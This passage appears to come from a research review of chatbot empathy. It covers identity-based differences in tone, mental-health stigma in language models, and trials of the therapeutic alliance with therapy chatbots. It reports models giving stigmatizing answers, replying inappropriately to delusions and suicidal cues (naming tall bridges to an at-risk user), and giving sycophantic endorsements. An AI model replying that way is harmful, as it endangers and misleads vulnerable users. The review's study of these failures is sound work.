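Here, s is the situation the user describes, a is the added attribute, and ∅ means no attribute was added. Y is the reply's score, and E is the average over all situations. A negative τ means that adding the attribute lowered the score.

Suppose researchers send four messages with and without the sentence "I have schizophrenia", and an accurate scorer rates the replies out of 10:

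| Message about | Without the sentence | With the sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing a job | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| A row with a sister | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Trouble sleeping | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Panic at work | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Average | 7 | 6 | −1 |

The audit correctly finds that the disclosure costs the user a point of empathy. Now suppose that the scorer gives an extra point to any reply that mentions the user's background, and that all four replies in the "with" column mention schizophrenia. Their scores rise to 7, the average difference becomes zero, and the gap disappears from the results. A scorer with the opposite habit could find a gap where there was none. In general:

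measured gap = true gap + (scorer's error on altered messages − scorer's error on originals)

Scoring errors bias the comparison between users when they depend on the attribute being tested. If a scorer rates every reply two points too high, the comparison is unaffected because the errors cancel out.

Empathy scores can also depend on who the human raters are. In *The Pursuit of Empathy* (2025), a study of small language models for people with post-traumatic stress disorder, non-White raters gave the same models slightly higher empathy scores than White raters did. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, the averages were 3.81 and 3.53. The differences weren't statistically significant, but they are a reason to have the same people score both replies in each pair. Otherwise, a difference between raters could be mistaken for a difference between replies.

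Almost any personal detail changes a chatbot's reply. Someone who adds "I'm a keen cyclist" may get a suggestion to go for a ride. Researchers could therefore mistake the effect of sharing anything personal for the effect of belonging to a particular group. To separate the two, *CompAIssionate Other* (2026), an audit from November, compares replies to users who disclose a marginalized identity with replies to users who disclose a majority identity, a personal detail unrelated to identity, or nothing.

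### Stigma towards people with a diagnosis

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of how language models treat mental illness. Moore also led the study of delusional chat logs described earlier. The researchers took vignettes, short descriptions of fictional people, from a US survey of public attitudes. Each person had symptoms of depression, schizophrenia or alcohol dependence, or only ordinary "daily troubles". The researchers varied the person's race, gender and education to make 72 vignettes.

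GPT-4o and four Llama models answered 14 multiple-choice questions about each vignette. Some concerned the causes of the person's situation. The others measured stigma by asking whether the model would work closely with, befriend, socialize with or live next door to the person, whether it would let them marry into the family, and whether they were likely to be violent. A system prompt told the models to act as expert therapists and not to stigmatize clients, so they had a good chance to do well.

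GPT-4o gave stigmatizing answers 38% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 75% of the time, and larger models weren't consistently less stigmatizing. The models showed the most stigma towards people with alcohol dependence or schizophrenia. Every model except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, showed significantly more stigma towards these conditions than towards depression. None showed any towards people with daily troubles. All five models always answered that they would not want the person with alcohol dependence to marry into the family, and Llama 3.1 405B almost always said the person with schizophrenia was likely to be violent.

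These answers are at most indirect evidence about tone. Questions about neighbours or in-laws are hypothetical for a chatbot, and a multiple-choice answer about a stranger may not predict how the model would write to a user with the same condition. Llama 2 70B also gave correctly formatted answers to only 198 of its 1,008 questions.

Moore and colleagues compared the models with 1,171 Americans who had answered the survey in 2018. GPT-4o showed less stigma than the public towards depression and about as much towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence. But the human results are a doubtful standard for judging the models, because respondents, oddly, showed more stigma towards daily troubles than towards schizophrenia or alcohol dependence.

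### Replies to clinical symptoms

The same study tested how models respond to users who describe symptoms. A psychiatrist on the team helped write ten prompts, two each for delusions, hallucinations, mania, suicidal thoughts, and obsessive-compulsive behaviour. Each came with a yes-or-no question for deciding whether the reply was appropriate. In one, the user says they know they are dead, and an appropriate reply tells them they are probably alive. In some runs, the researchers placed the prompt partway through a transcript of real therapy.

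On average, the models replied inappropriately at least 20% of the time. They did best on mania, where almost every reply was appropriate, and worst on delusions, where GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B replied appropriately only about 45% of the time. About 80% of replies to suicidal thoughts were appropriate. When a user who had just lost their job asked about tall bridges, GPT-4o expressed sympathy, recommended seeing a professional and then named tall bridges.

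Sixteen licensed US therapists, with an average of seven years in practice, each answered half of the prompts given to the models. Of their replies, 93% were appropriate, a significantly higher share than for any model. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o graded the models' replies, while one researcher graded the therapists'. GPT-4o did agree closely with two human graders on a sample. The standard for delusions is also debatable, since it requires a reply to question or contradict the belief, and therapists generally avoid arguing with delusions. Even so, the therapists met this standard far more often than the models did.

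Five commercial therapy chatbots did even worse, replying appropriately about half the time. Noni, from the support platform 7 Cups, answered the user who believed they were dead by referring to the user's difficult feelings "after passing away". Ten replies from each product are too few to rank the products reliably.

These results suggest that support varies with the user's condition, though the prompts for different conditions also involved different tasks. It may be easier to withhold advice about a dangerous stunt from someone with mania than to contradict a delusion kindly.

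### Stigma in newer models' reasoning

The models in that study are old by late-2026 standards. *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (Sankar, Nafar and colleagues, 2026) extended the vignette test to eight newer or similar models, including Claude Opus 4.5, and added vignettes for bipolar disorder, borderline personality disorder, eating disorders and psychosis. It also asked the models to write out their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 then searched that reasoning for stigmatizing statements, using categories from two clinical psychologists.

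The reasoning contained much more stigma than the final answers. One model accepted a woman with depression into the family because her condition was treatable, which implies that it might have rejected someone whose condition wasn't. Assumptions about danger mostly concerned schizophrenia and alcohol dependence, the conditions that fared worst in the earlier study.

Giving the models a therapist role usually made their final answers less stigmatizing but their reasoning more so, partly because models playing therapists tended to describe ordinary troubles as symptoms. For the "daily troubles" vignettes, the judge found 18 stigmatizing statements from Claude Opus 4.5 and between 40 and 58 from each of the other models in the main comparison. The models lean by default towards describing ordinary troubles as illness, and developers who write "you are an expert therapist" in a system prompt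 may encourage this.

The count probably overstates prejudice for some conditions. Most of the statements about eating disorders and bipolar disorder counted as stigma because they treated the behaviour as a sign of illness, but the researchers had written those vignettes to describe symptoms. Claude Opus 4.5 graded its own reasoning alongside its competitors'. Its grades agreed well with human labels on 100 examples, but this doesn't rule out bias in favour of its own reasoning. BetterHelp funded the study and employed the researchers. It sells online therapy, so it has a commercial interest in how chatbots compare with human care.

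Sankar and colleagues report that race and gender did not affect the vignette results in their own data or in earlier research. Most evidence on race comes from studies of replies to people seeking help.

### Race, from GPT-4 to newer models

*Can AI Relate* (Gabriel, Puri and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's replies to Reddit posts by people of different races. The posters rarely stated their race, so the researchers had GPT-4 infer it from the text. An automatic scorer then rated the replies for emotional warmth, understanding and interest in the person's experience. Depending on the prompt, replies to posters GPT-4 took to be Black scored 2% to 15% lower than replies to those it took to be White or whose race it couldn't infer. Replies to posters it took to be Asian scored 5% to 17% lower.

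These figures come from different people writing about different problems, and the sample included only 47 posts by apparently White users. In a paired test, the researchers also took 11 posts that gave no clue to the writer's identity and added either a direct statement of race and gender or an indirect hint, such as a hairstyle. Averaging their results across gender and type of clue gives GPT-4 an overall empathy score of 0.50 for Black posters and 0.51 for White ones, on a scale from 0 to 2. Members of the public who answered the same posts scored 0.41 and 0.46.

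The larger gap on real posts may therefore have come from what people wrote about and how they wrote it. That could still be unfair if GPT-4 responded less warmly to problems or ways of writing that are more common among Black users, but the remedy would differ from the one for prejudice triggered by the word "Black". The paired test could also have missed a modest effect because it used 11 base posts.

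One attempted remedy was to tell the model to consider the poster's demographics. This removed the statistically significant differences for GPT-4 but not for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was more empathetic overall, so newer models don't necessarily have a warmer default tone.

More recent audits have found a subtler problem, where replies are supportive but make assumptions about the user. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports that telling ChatGPT about an LGBTQIA+ identity left its practical guidance intact but consistently changed its framing of the conversation, with some subtle stereotyping. *CompAIssionate Other* reports that when users from marginalized groups described suicidal thoughts or other distress, several models more often blamed it on adversity they assumed the user had faced because of their identity.

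Suppose a lesbian student writes that she can't sleep before her exams, and the chatbot answers that living with rejection must be exhausting. The reply may score well for warmth, but she never mentioned rejection, and she still has no help with her exams. The same guess might be right for another user, so the chatbot should ask whether the user's identity is related to the problem. An audit that compares only average empathy scores would miss these assumptions about identity.

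### Culture and language

Malik and colleagues tested culture along with age and gender. They made 315 personas by combining eight cultural groups, six age bands and four genders; some personas left out one or more of these attributes. Four models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, received each persona with 300 real accounts of emotional experiences. The models had to identify the emotion in each account and write a reply.

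When the researchers added one attribute at a time, personas from "Confucian" cultures, a category covering several East Asian countries, got the lowest empathy scores in all four models. The replies also contained stereotypes. Llama 3 70B was unusually likely to use "filial" and "piety" with Confucian personas, "dude" with men and "grog" with people from English-speaking countries.

The differences often shrank when personas combined several attributes. Being over 55 lowered Llama's score for exploring the user's feelings by 0.667 points on a two-point scale when age was the only attribute, but by 0.003 when personas included other attributes too. Real users have an age, a gender and a culture at the same time, so testing one attribute at a time may exaggerate the differences in how chatbots respond to them.

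The test is also artificial because the models were given explicit labels and told to tailor their replies to them, which is likely to encourage stereotypes. Few users would tell a chatbot that they belong to a Confucian culture. The automatic scorer used the same empathy framework as Gabriel and colleagues, so a flaw in that framework could affect both studies. For example, if it gives higher scores to open talk about feelings, it may underrate restrained replies that some users would prefer.

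A cultural label in a prompt also doesn't show how a chatbot sounds in another language. In its March 2026 announcement of GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's style in languages such as Japanese and Korean could sound "stilted or overly literal", but gave no measurements. Both languages mark politeness and social distance in verb endings. A chatbot writing in Japanese has to choose a level of formality in nearly every sentence, whereas English often leaves it open, so a literal translation of a warm English reply can sound impersonal or too familiar. This is a default skew within Japanese and also an identity gap between Japanese and English speakers.

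### Do different people want different tones?

Differences in tone between users would be less troubling if they matched what those users wanted. In *How Would You Like Your AI to Respond?*, Huang, Xu and Hong (2026) asked 51 people to choose among replies with no, moderate or deep emotion in 12 situations, such as a promotion, insomnia and a death. Preferences varied significantly with the situation. People more often chose deep emotion for a promotion or a dream job, and moderate emotion for regret over past mistakes. The study found no significant effect of gender on these preferences.

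Huang and colleagues conclude that a chatbot should adapt to what is happening to users rather than to assumptions about who they are. They recommend moderate emotion as the default. Replies with moderate emotion got an average satisfaction rating of 7.98, compared with 7.96 for deep emotion and 4.96 for no emotion, but opinions of deep emotion varied more than opinions of moderate emotion.

The study is too small to rule out modest gender differences, and it didn't compare cultures. Comparisons between individual situations weren't significant after correction for multiple tests, so the pattern for any one situation is tentative. Participants also read prewritten replies to other people's stories, and someone who chooses a deeply emotional reply to a fictional bereavement might find the same reply overwhelming after a real bereavement.

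### Does distressing text change the chatbot's mood?

A user's mood can affect the text a model produces, and one experiment has led some people to ask whether the model has moods of its own. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a questionnaire psychologists use to measure how anxious people feel at that moment. It has 20 statements, such as "I am tense", each rated from 1 to 4, so totals run from 20 to 80. In people, a score of 45 or more counts as high anxiety.

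GPT-4 averaged 30.8 when given only the questions. When the researchers put a first-person account of a trauma, such as an ambush or a road accident, before each question, the average rose to 67.8. Adding a relaxation exercise after the account lowered it to 44.4. Neutral text had much smaller effects, so the emotional content mattered, not just the extra words.

The result shows that distressing text strongly affects what GPT-4 writes next, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4 felt anxious. A language model continues the text it receives, and after a frightening first-person story, "very much so" is a likely answer to "I am tense". The researchers also sent each question separately and repeated the story every time, so the score doesn't measure a mood that lasted from one question to the next. Ben-Zion and colleagues call "state anxiety" a metaphor and say that language models can't experience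 emotions in a human way. The questionnaire can't show whether GPT-4 has feelings, because a model trained on human writing could give the same answers either way.

A user's account of trauma might make the chatbot's replies worse, but the experiment didn't test this, because GPT-4 answered only the questionnaire and never replied to a person in distress. The researchers base this concern on earlier work in which anxiety-inducing prompts made models more biased. They suggest developers could insert relaxation text into conversations, but note that doing so without telling users raises questions of consent.

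Conversations between people and chatbots are harder to interpret. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, people talked with versions of GPT-4 that played an anxious or a non-anxious character. The sentiment of GPT-4's messages was associated with the sentiment of the participants' messages. But the researchers had told GPT-4 which character to play, so the participants may have been matching the chatbot's tone rather than the chatbot matching theirs.

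### From unequal tone to trust and disclosure

Unequal tone could do lasting harm if it made some users trust a chatbot less and tell it less. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue that when a system repeatedly misreads a group's emotions, for example by treating reasonable anger as aggression, members of that group may start to hide what they feel because they expect to be misunderstood. They call the misreading an "emotional injustice". Their argument about self-censorship is philosophical, and they report no measurements of what users held back.

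The evidence is much stronger for the early steps in this chain than for the later ones:

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Replies differ with the user's identity | Measured | Audits such as those by Malik and colleagues, mostly with invented users |
| Tone affects how satisfied people are | Measured | Ratings of prewritten replies in the study by Huang and colleagues |
| Users who get worse replies trust the chatbot less | Inferred | Satisfaction is not trust, and the audits didn't follow users |
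| Users who feel misread disclose less | Inferred | The argument by Ifländer and colleagues |
| Less disclosure makes danger harder to detect | Inferred | Classifiers can act only on what users type |
| Less trust and disclosure weaken the alliance | Inferred | Theories of the bond between client and therapist |

This can happen even when users don't know that someone else got a better reply. The student with exams can tell that the chatbot has made an assumption about her without seeing what it would have told a straight classmate. A slightly cooler tone is harder to recognize because she has nothing to compare it with, and she may just conclude that the chatbot isn't much help.

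Some people turn to chatbots because they fear being judged by humans. Someone who expects prejudice from a doctor may therefore tell a chatbot more, even if its replies are somewhat biased. An audit of replies can't show whether this effect is larger than any drop in disclosure caused by biased replies, because it doesn't include what real users say next.

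## Does tone affect the therapeutic alliance and whether people get better?

Unequal tone across users matters most if tone affects recovery, which nobody has yet shown. In human therapy, clients who report a stronger alliance tend to improve more, and many chatbot users report alliance scores similar to those clients' scores. But in the largest trial comparing empathic replies with neutral ones, the empathic version kept more people taking part without leaving them less depressed than the neutral group.

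### Alliance and empathy in human therapy

In 2018 the psychologist Christoph Flückiger and colleagues pooled 295 studies of the alliance, covering more than 30,000 clients. Most of the studies measured the alliance once during therapy and the outcome at the end. *Psychotherapy Works*, a review, gives the pooled correlation as 0.278, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.256 to 0.299. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in outcomes that goes along with the alliance:

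0.278² = 0.077, or about 8%

The remaining 92% of the variation in outcomes is associated with other factors, such as how ill people were, what happened in their lives and measurement error. But 8% can still correspond to a sizeable difference in recovery. If half of all clients had a strong alliance, half of all clients recovered, and the two correlated at 0.278, about 64% of the clients with a strong alliance would recover, compared with 36% of the others.

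Robert Elliott and colleagues published a similar analysis of therapists' empathy in the same year. Across 82 groups of clients, the pooled correlation between empathy and outcome was 0.28. Ratings of empathy by clients, therapists or observers predicted outcome better than tests of how accurately therapists guessed what clients were thinking. The results for empathy and alliance can't be added together, because an empathic therapist usually has a better alliance too.

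### Does the alliance cause the improvement?

Improvement may strengthen the alliance. For example, a client who starts sleeping better in the third week may give the therapist some of the credit and rate the alliance more highly. According to *The impact of working alliance in managing youth anxiety and depression*, Webb and colleagues reported in 2014 that the alliance predicted later changes in depression, but also that clients who had already improved reported a stronger alliance.

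Researchers try to separate the two by measuring both at every session. In simplified form, they estimate:

symptoms next session = b × alliance now + c × symptoms now + everything else

If b is negative, a stronger alliance at one session goes with fewer symptoms at the next, even when current symptoms are equally bad. Swapping alliance and symptoms tests whether symptoms predict later alliance. *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* describes a meta-analysis that tested both directions within individual clients and found links both ways over the first seven sessions. Comparing clients with themselves rules out some other explanations, such as that easy-going people both like their therapists and recover faster.

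Differences between therapists are further evidence that the alliance helps. Therapists whose clients report better alliances on average also get somewhat better results, which is hard to explain by the clients' improvement alone. But those therapists may also be better at other parts of the job. *Improving treatment outcomes for adolescents with borderline personality disorder* cites support from instrumental-variable analysis, a statistical method that relies on a factor that affects the outcome only by changing the alliance. Such factors are hard to find, and researchers usually have to assume that the one they use doesn't affect the outcome in other ways.

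A randomized trial would be more convincing, but ethics committees would not let researchers assign clients to a bad relationship. *Synchrony in Psychotherapy* says that the alliance's importance remains controversial, partly because researchers often judge therapy by the standards of medicine, where an antibiotic should work whoever prescribes it. The evidence favours the view that a good alliance helps clients recover and that recovery also strengthens the alliance. If so, the alliance probably contributes less to recovery than the 8% suggests.

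Results are less consistent when technology delivers part of the treatment. *Therapeutic Alliance in Technology-Based Interventions for the Treatment of Depression* found five studies that compared alliance with outcome. In one, the alliance at six weeks predicted outcome in face-to-face therapy but not when clients also used an online program. Another found a link only when treatment combined the two. In a third, clients who reported a better alliance after three weeks with an internet program improved more, even after the researchers adjusted for early improvement.

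### Measuring a bond with software

Most of the chatbot trials use the short revised Working Alliance Inventory, a questionnaire that covers Bordin's goals, tasks and bond and gives a score from 1 to 5. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe digital alliance questionnaires in *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*. The Digital Working Alliance Inventory has six items on a seven-point scale, and a lower score means a stronger alliance. The mobile Agnew Relationship Measure has 25 items covering bond, partnership, confidence, openness and how far the client takes the initiative, and a higher score means a stronger alliance.

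The bond items are hard to interpret when the therapist is a program. In the original inventory, clients say whether they believe the therapist likes them. A chatbot user who agrees may mean only that the app is friendly, or may believe it is fond of them. Both answers get the same score, although the second reflects a misconception that could do harm.

Scores on the 1-to-5 scale are much alike for very different products:

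| Chatbot | How it produced replies | When users answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wysa | Mainly scripted | Within 5 days of installing | 3.64 overall, 3.98 for bond |
| Woebot, rules-based | Scripted | Day 3 and end of trial | 3.6, then 3.9, for bond |
| Woebot, generative | Language model with guardrails | Day 3 and end of trial | 3.8, then 3.9, for bond |
| Therabot | Fine-tuned language model | After 4 weeks | 3.59 overall |

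The Wysa figures come from *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (Beatty, Malik and colleagues, 2022), and some of that team worked for Wysa. Of the 1,205 users who answered the first questionnaire, only 226 answered again three days later, so people who disliked the app may have dropped out.

People can evidently report a bond with a chatbot within days, as readily when it follows a script as when it uses a language model. Bonds with software may form easily, early scores may mostly reflect a good first impression, or the questionnaire may not be sensitive enough to detect differences between chatbots.

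### The Therabot trial

The strongest evidence that a generative chatbot can reduce symptoms comes from the 2025 trial of Therabot by Heinz and colleagues. In the trial, 106 people received the chatbot and 104 went on a waiting list. All had significant symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives the trial's size as 106, which leaves out the people on the waiting list.

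The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that after four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 on the waiting list. The scores come from the PHQ-9, a nine-question scale that runs from 0 to 27. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22 points, respectively. The gap of about 3.5 points is large enough for patients to notice. Anxiety and weight concerns also improved more with Therabot, each by about 0.8 standard deviations at four weeks, which is conventionally a large effect.

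A waiting list is a weak comparison, though. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, while the Therabot group got daily reminders, an average of six hours of conversation, and staff who read the chatbot's messages and contacted them if something went wrong. Any of this might have helped, whatever the chatbot's tone. About 27% of participants were also having other treatment. Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* calls for comparing the chatbot with an active control and with the same amount of in-person therapy.

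The trial is weaker evidence about the alliance than the headlines suggested. The average score of 3.59 was similar to published scores for outpatient psychotherapy, but the trial included no human therapists. Scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.27 on a scale with a four-point range, so many users must have felt little alliance. The waiting-list group had no therapist to rate, so the score can't be compared between the groups.

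### Empathic replies against "Uh-huh"

*Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes* (So, Sekizawa and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that comes closest to varying tone. The trial, in Japan, randomly assigned 1,187 adults to one of two versions of an online course in cognitive behavioural therapy or to a waiting list. Both versions had the same six weekly sessions, with a video and an exercise in questioning negative thoughts.

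In one version, an animated character gave sympathetic replies to what people wrote, with a matching expression, and advised them on filling in the exercise. In the other, the character kept a neutral face and said things like "Uh-huh". The researchers told both groups only that the course used "the latest technology", so participants didn't know which version they had.

| Average PHQ-9 score | Empathic version | Neutral version | Waiting list |
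|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 8.79 | 8.73 | 8.81 |
| Week 7 | 7.90 | 7.75 | 8.28 |
| Three months later | 7.37 | 7.17 | 7.86 |

The neutral version did very slightly better than the empathic one, but none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. Satisfaction was about the same with both. People kept up the exercises longer with the empathic version, however. About half of each group did the first week's exercise, and by week six the share had fallen to just over 40% with the empathic version and around 30% with the neutral one.

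So and colleagues attribute the difference in participation to the sympathy rather than the advice. People who received an empathic message in the first week had about ten times the odds of doing an exercise in every later week. That figure is probably inflated, because people who skipped the first exercise couldn't receive the message, and people who skip the first week tend to skip others. The difference in participation between the randomized groups is more trustworthy, but it doesn't separate the effect of sympathy from that of advice.

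The researchers also looked separately at people who had at least mild symptoms and attended three or more sessions. At week seven, only the neutral group had improved significantly more than the waiting list. Three months later, only the empathic group had a significantly smaller share of people scoring 10 or more, a common threshold for probable depression. These results are weak evidence. The version people received affected whether they kept attending, so the groups were no longer random, and one result favors the neutral version while the other favors the empathic one.

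The trial might have missed a real benefit for several good reasons. The course did little, most participants had mild symptoms with little room to improve, and half never started. Even without dropouts, a trial of this size could reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more on the PHQ-9. The software was also an older system that drew on 28,718 earlier course records, and a current language model can respond far more closely to what someone has written. Still, in this trial, the best test so far, people stayed longer but did not recover more.

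### Better understanding, same bond

Woebot's makers ran a similar comparison with a language model in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025). They randomly assigned 160 adults to use either the scripted Woebot or a generative version with guardrails for two weeks. Both versions had the same friendly character and tools.

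The chatbot summarized a user's problem and asked whether the summary was right, much as Rogers recommended. Users confirmed the generative version's summary 98% of the time and the scripted version's 69% of the time. Yet by the end, the average bond score was 3.9 in both groups, and satisfaction was almost identical.

This may fit the pattern Elliott and colleagues found in human therapy, where perceived empathy predicts outcome better than accuracy does. Or the trial may have been too small, since with about 80 people in each group it would reliably detect only a difference of at least about half a point in the bond score. Campellone and colleagues say they didn't design it to compare the groups statistically. They also didn't measure symptoms, so the trial can't show whether being understood more often helped anyone recover.

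### Other trials with good alliances and modest results

A good alliance doesn't guarantee much improvement. In *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety*, a trial published in October 2026, new mothers reported high satisfaction and a strong alliance, but the effect on depression was modest.

Another 2026 trial tested Wysa with people in London waiting for therapy from the National Health Service. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* reports that the average change in depression over 12 weeks was 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. Users appreciated having the app, but its limited conversational ability put some of them off. The researchers randomized only 76 people and lost touch with 30, so the result is compatible with either a useful benefit or none.

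*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis from November 2026, found that these chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations across ten studies but had almost no effect on anxiety (0.03) across eight. Therabot's large effect on anxiety is therefore unusual and needs to be replicated.

Few trials show whether the alliance contributed to improvement. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025) reviewed 14 studies, and its summary lists an alliance result for only two: the Therabot trial and a one-week trial of XiaoE, a Chinese chatbot, with 148 students. XiaoE produced a stronger alliance and a greater reduction in depression than a general chatbot did. The stronger alliance may have helped reduce depression, but XiaoE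 also taught cognitive behavioural therapy and the general chatbot didn't, which could explain the difference just as well.

### Who forms a bond, and what it changes

Xu and colleagues ran the study of Woebot and Wysa that *TherapyProbe* cites. They followed 26 people (*TherapyProbe* gives 24) for four weeks, collecting weekly surveys and screenshots, and then interviewed them. Eighteen people, some with low well-being and some with high, reported at least a light bond with one of the chatbots.

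Caring replies and informal language helped, but participants also wanted advice that worked, privacy, a way of answering that suited them, and the right amount of control. Some liked the chatbot to lead while others found that irritating, so the same manner could strengthen one person's bond with it and weaken another's.

The team's next study, *Affective and Goal-Oriented Factors of Relationship Formation in the Digital Therapeutic Alliance*, tested Wysa and Youper with 56 people and came to a similar conclusion. According to the CHI 2026 map's review of the study, emotional support and help towards a goal mainly accounted for users' relationship with the chatbot, and trust and satisfaction seemed to follow from these. This fits Bordin's view that a bond is one part of an alliance, and it suggests that making a chatbot warmer would improve only some of what users value.

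A bond with a chatbot may also affect how much people are willing to tell it. Cheng (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Support University Counseling?*, randomly assigned 388 students at three Chinese institutions to talk with a language model or read standard mental-health information. Those who talked with the model reported a stronger alliance and more willingness to disclose, and the alliance statistically accounted for part of the difference in disclosure. The model was weaker at recognizing crises than general distress, so people might confide more in a system that doesn't always detect how serious their situation is.

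Almost any conversation should produce more of an alliance than an information page, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of tone. It also measured willingness to disclose rather than actual disclosure, and it excluded students in acute crisis, whose disclosures matter most.

### Why high empathy ratings are weak evidence

Much of the optimism about chatbots' empathy comes from studies in which outsiders read single replies. Quartz describes the best known, a 2023 study by John Ayers and colleagues. Health professionals compared doctors' and ChatGPT's answers to 195 questions from a Reddit forum. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. But the doctors were volunteering between other tasks, and their typical answer was 52 words long, compared with 211 for ChatGPT.

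In a 2025 study, 830 people read replies that 13 therapists and GPT-4 had written to couple-therapy scenarios. They could hardly tell the therapists' replies from GPT-4's, and they rated GPT-4's higher for warmth and connection. None of the readers had the problem described, and no one checked whether the people in the scenarios would have felt understood, come back the next week or got better.

Outside ratings can be informative. In Elliott and colleagues' analysis, observers' ratings of human therapists predicted outcome. But researchers could check those ratings against what later happened to real clients, which nobody has done for these chatbot replies.

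Readers may also favor the wrong qualities in a reply. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna reply to 2,991 Reddit posts in three ways: with no instructions, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. Two other language models then scored each reply for soothing the writer, reframing the situation (offering another way to see it) and endorsing the writer's view of who or what was to blame.

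| Change from the reply without instructions, in standard deviations | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframing | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorsing | +0.21 | −0.10 |

Both characters were more soothing, but the friend agreed more and the therapist agreed less. Across all replies, soothing and agreeing were almost unrelated, which is encouraging for developers who want warmth without sycophancy.

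Ninety-four members of the public then judged a sample of the replies. They rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4). In 30 instances, two clinically trained raters agreed that a reply endorsed the writer's view. A majority of the public raters noticed the endorsement in only 60% of these, even though the researchers had asked them to look for it. With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly be between 42% and 75%. The trained raters also agreed with each other much less about endorsement than about soothing.

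Endorsement is sometimes appropriate, because some people have been treated unfairly. Chi and colleagues didn't measure how the replies affected people. But Quartz reports an experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which a single agreeable answer left people more certain they were right and less willing to admit their part in a conflict. A reply that pleases its reader can therefore make a conflict harder to resolve.

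### Loneliness and reliance on ChatGPT

A warm chatbot could also help someone through a bad evening and, over months, replace their friends. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied this in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). They used software to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, so an average over all users could hide harm to that group.

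The team also ran a 28-day trial with nearly 1,000 people, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports in more detail. Participants used ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. The researchers also assigned them to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked.

Comparing the two voices tests only spoken tone, and in people who weren't seeking treatment. The results don't clearly favour warmth or neutrality. At first, both voices seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Talking about personal matters left people slightly lonelier than open-ended conversation did, but tended to make them less dependent.

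The amount of use predicted outcomes more consistently than the voice did. In every condition, people who used ChatGPT more each day tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it, and to spend less time with others. The researchers didn't assign how much people used it, so some may have talked to ChatGPT more because they were lonely. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made the average participant more or less lonely.

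In *Relationship-Centered Care*, Shukla, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should design chatbots to help people build human relationships, rather than to strengthen the bond between user and chatbot, which may displace those relationships. This is a position paper with no trial behind it, but it raises a problem for anyone who treats a high alliance score as a success. A human therapist's bond with a client normally leads towards an ending, whereas a subscription app has no natural last session.

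### An experiment that changes only the phrasing

Almost no trial varies tone alone. Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list tests everything about the chatbot at once. Comparing two chatbots is better, but they usually differ in more than tone. For example, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy with ChatGPT, so a difference between them could come from the therapy. Retraining one model to be warmer may also change its accuracy and how readily it agrees with users, as happened in the *Nature* study.

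Moshirpour, Moshirpour and Sun (2026), in *Mental Health Chatbots*, propose a cleaner experiment in which about 50 people would talk through a scenario with a scripted chatbot. Everyone would get the same coping advice, such as a grounding exercise, and the same notice that the chatbot isn't a professional service. For half of them, the chatbot would also say things like "It sounds like you've been carrying a lot lately" and ask which part felt hardest. The other half would get the advice in neutral language. Participants would rate how warm the chatbot seemed, to confirm that the two versions differed, and then how empathic and trustworthy they found it.

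A clear result would show that phrasing alone can make people feel understood or trust a chatbot more. The study would also test whether previous experience with chatbots changes the effect on trust, since regular users may have learned to discount stock phrases of sympathy.

The two versions would still differ in more than tone, strictly defined. A question about what felt hardest invites the user to say more, and "that makes a lot of sense" comments on their reaction. Moshirpour and colleagues also want to know whether warm phrasing seems empathic because it makes people feel validated. But one of their validation items, "The chatbot understood how I was feeling", is very close to perceived empathy itself, so validation and empathy scores would probably rise together whether or not that explanation is right.

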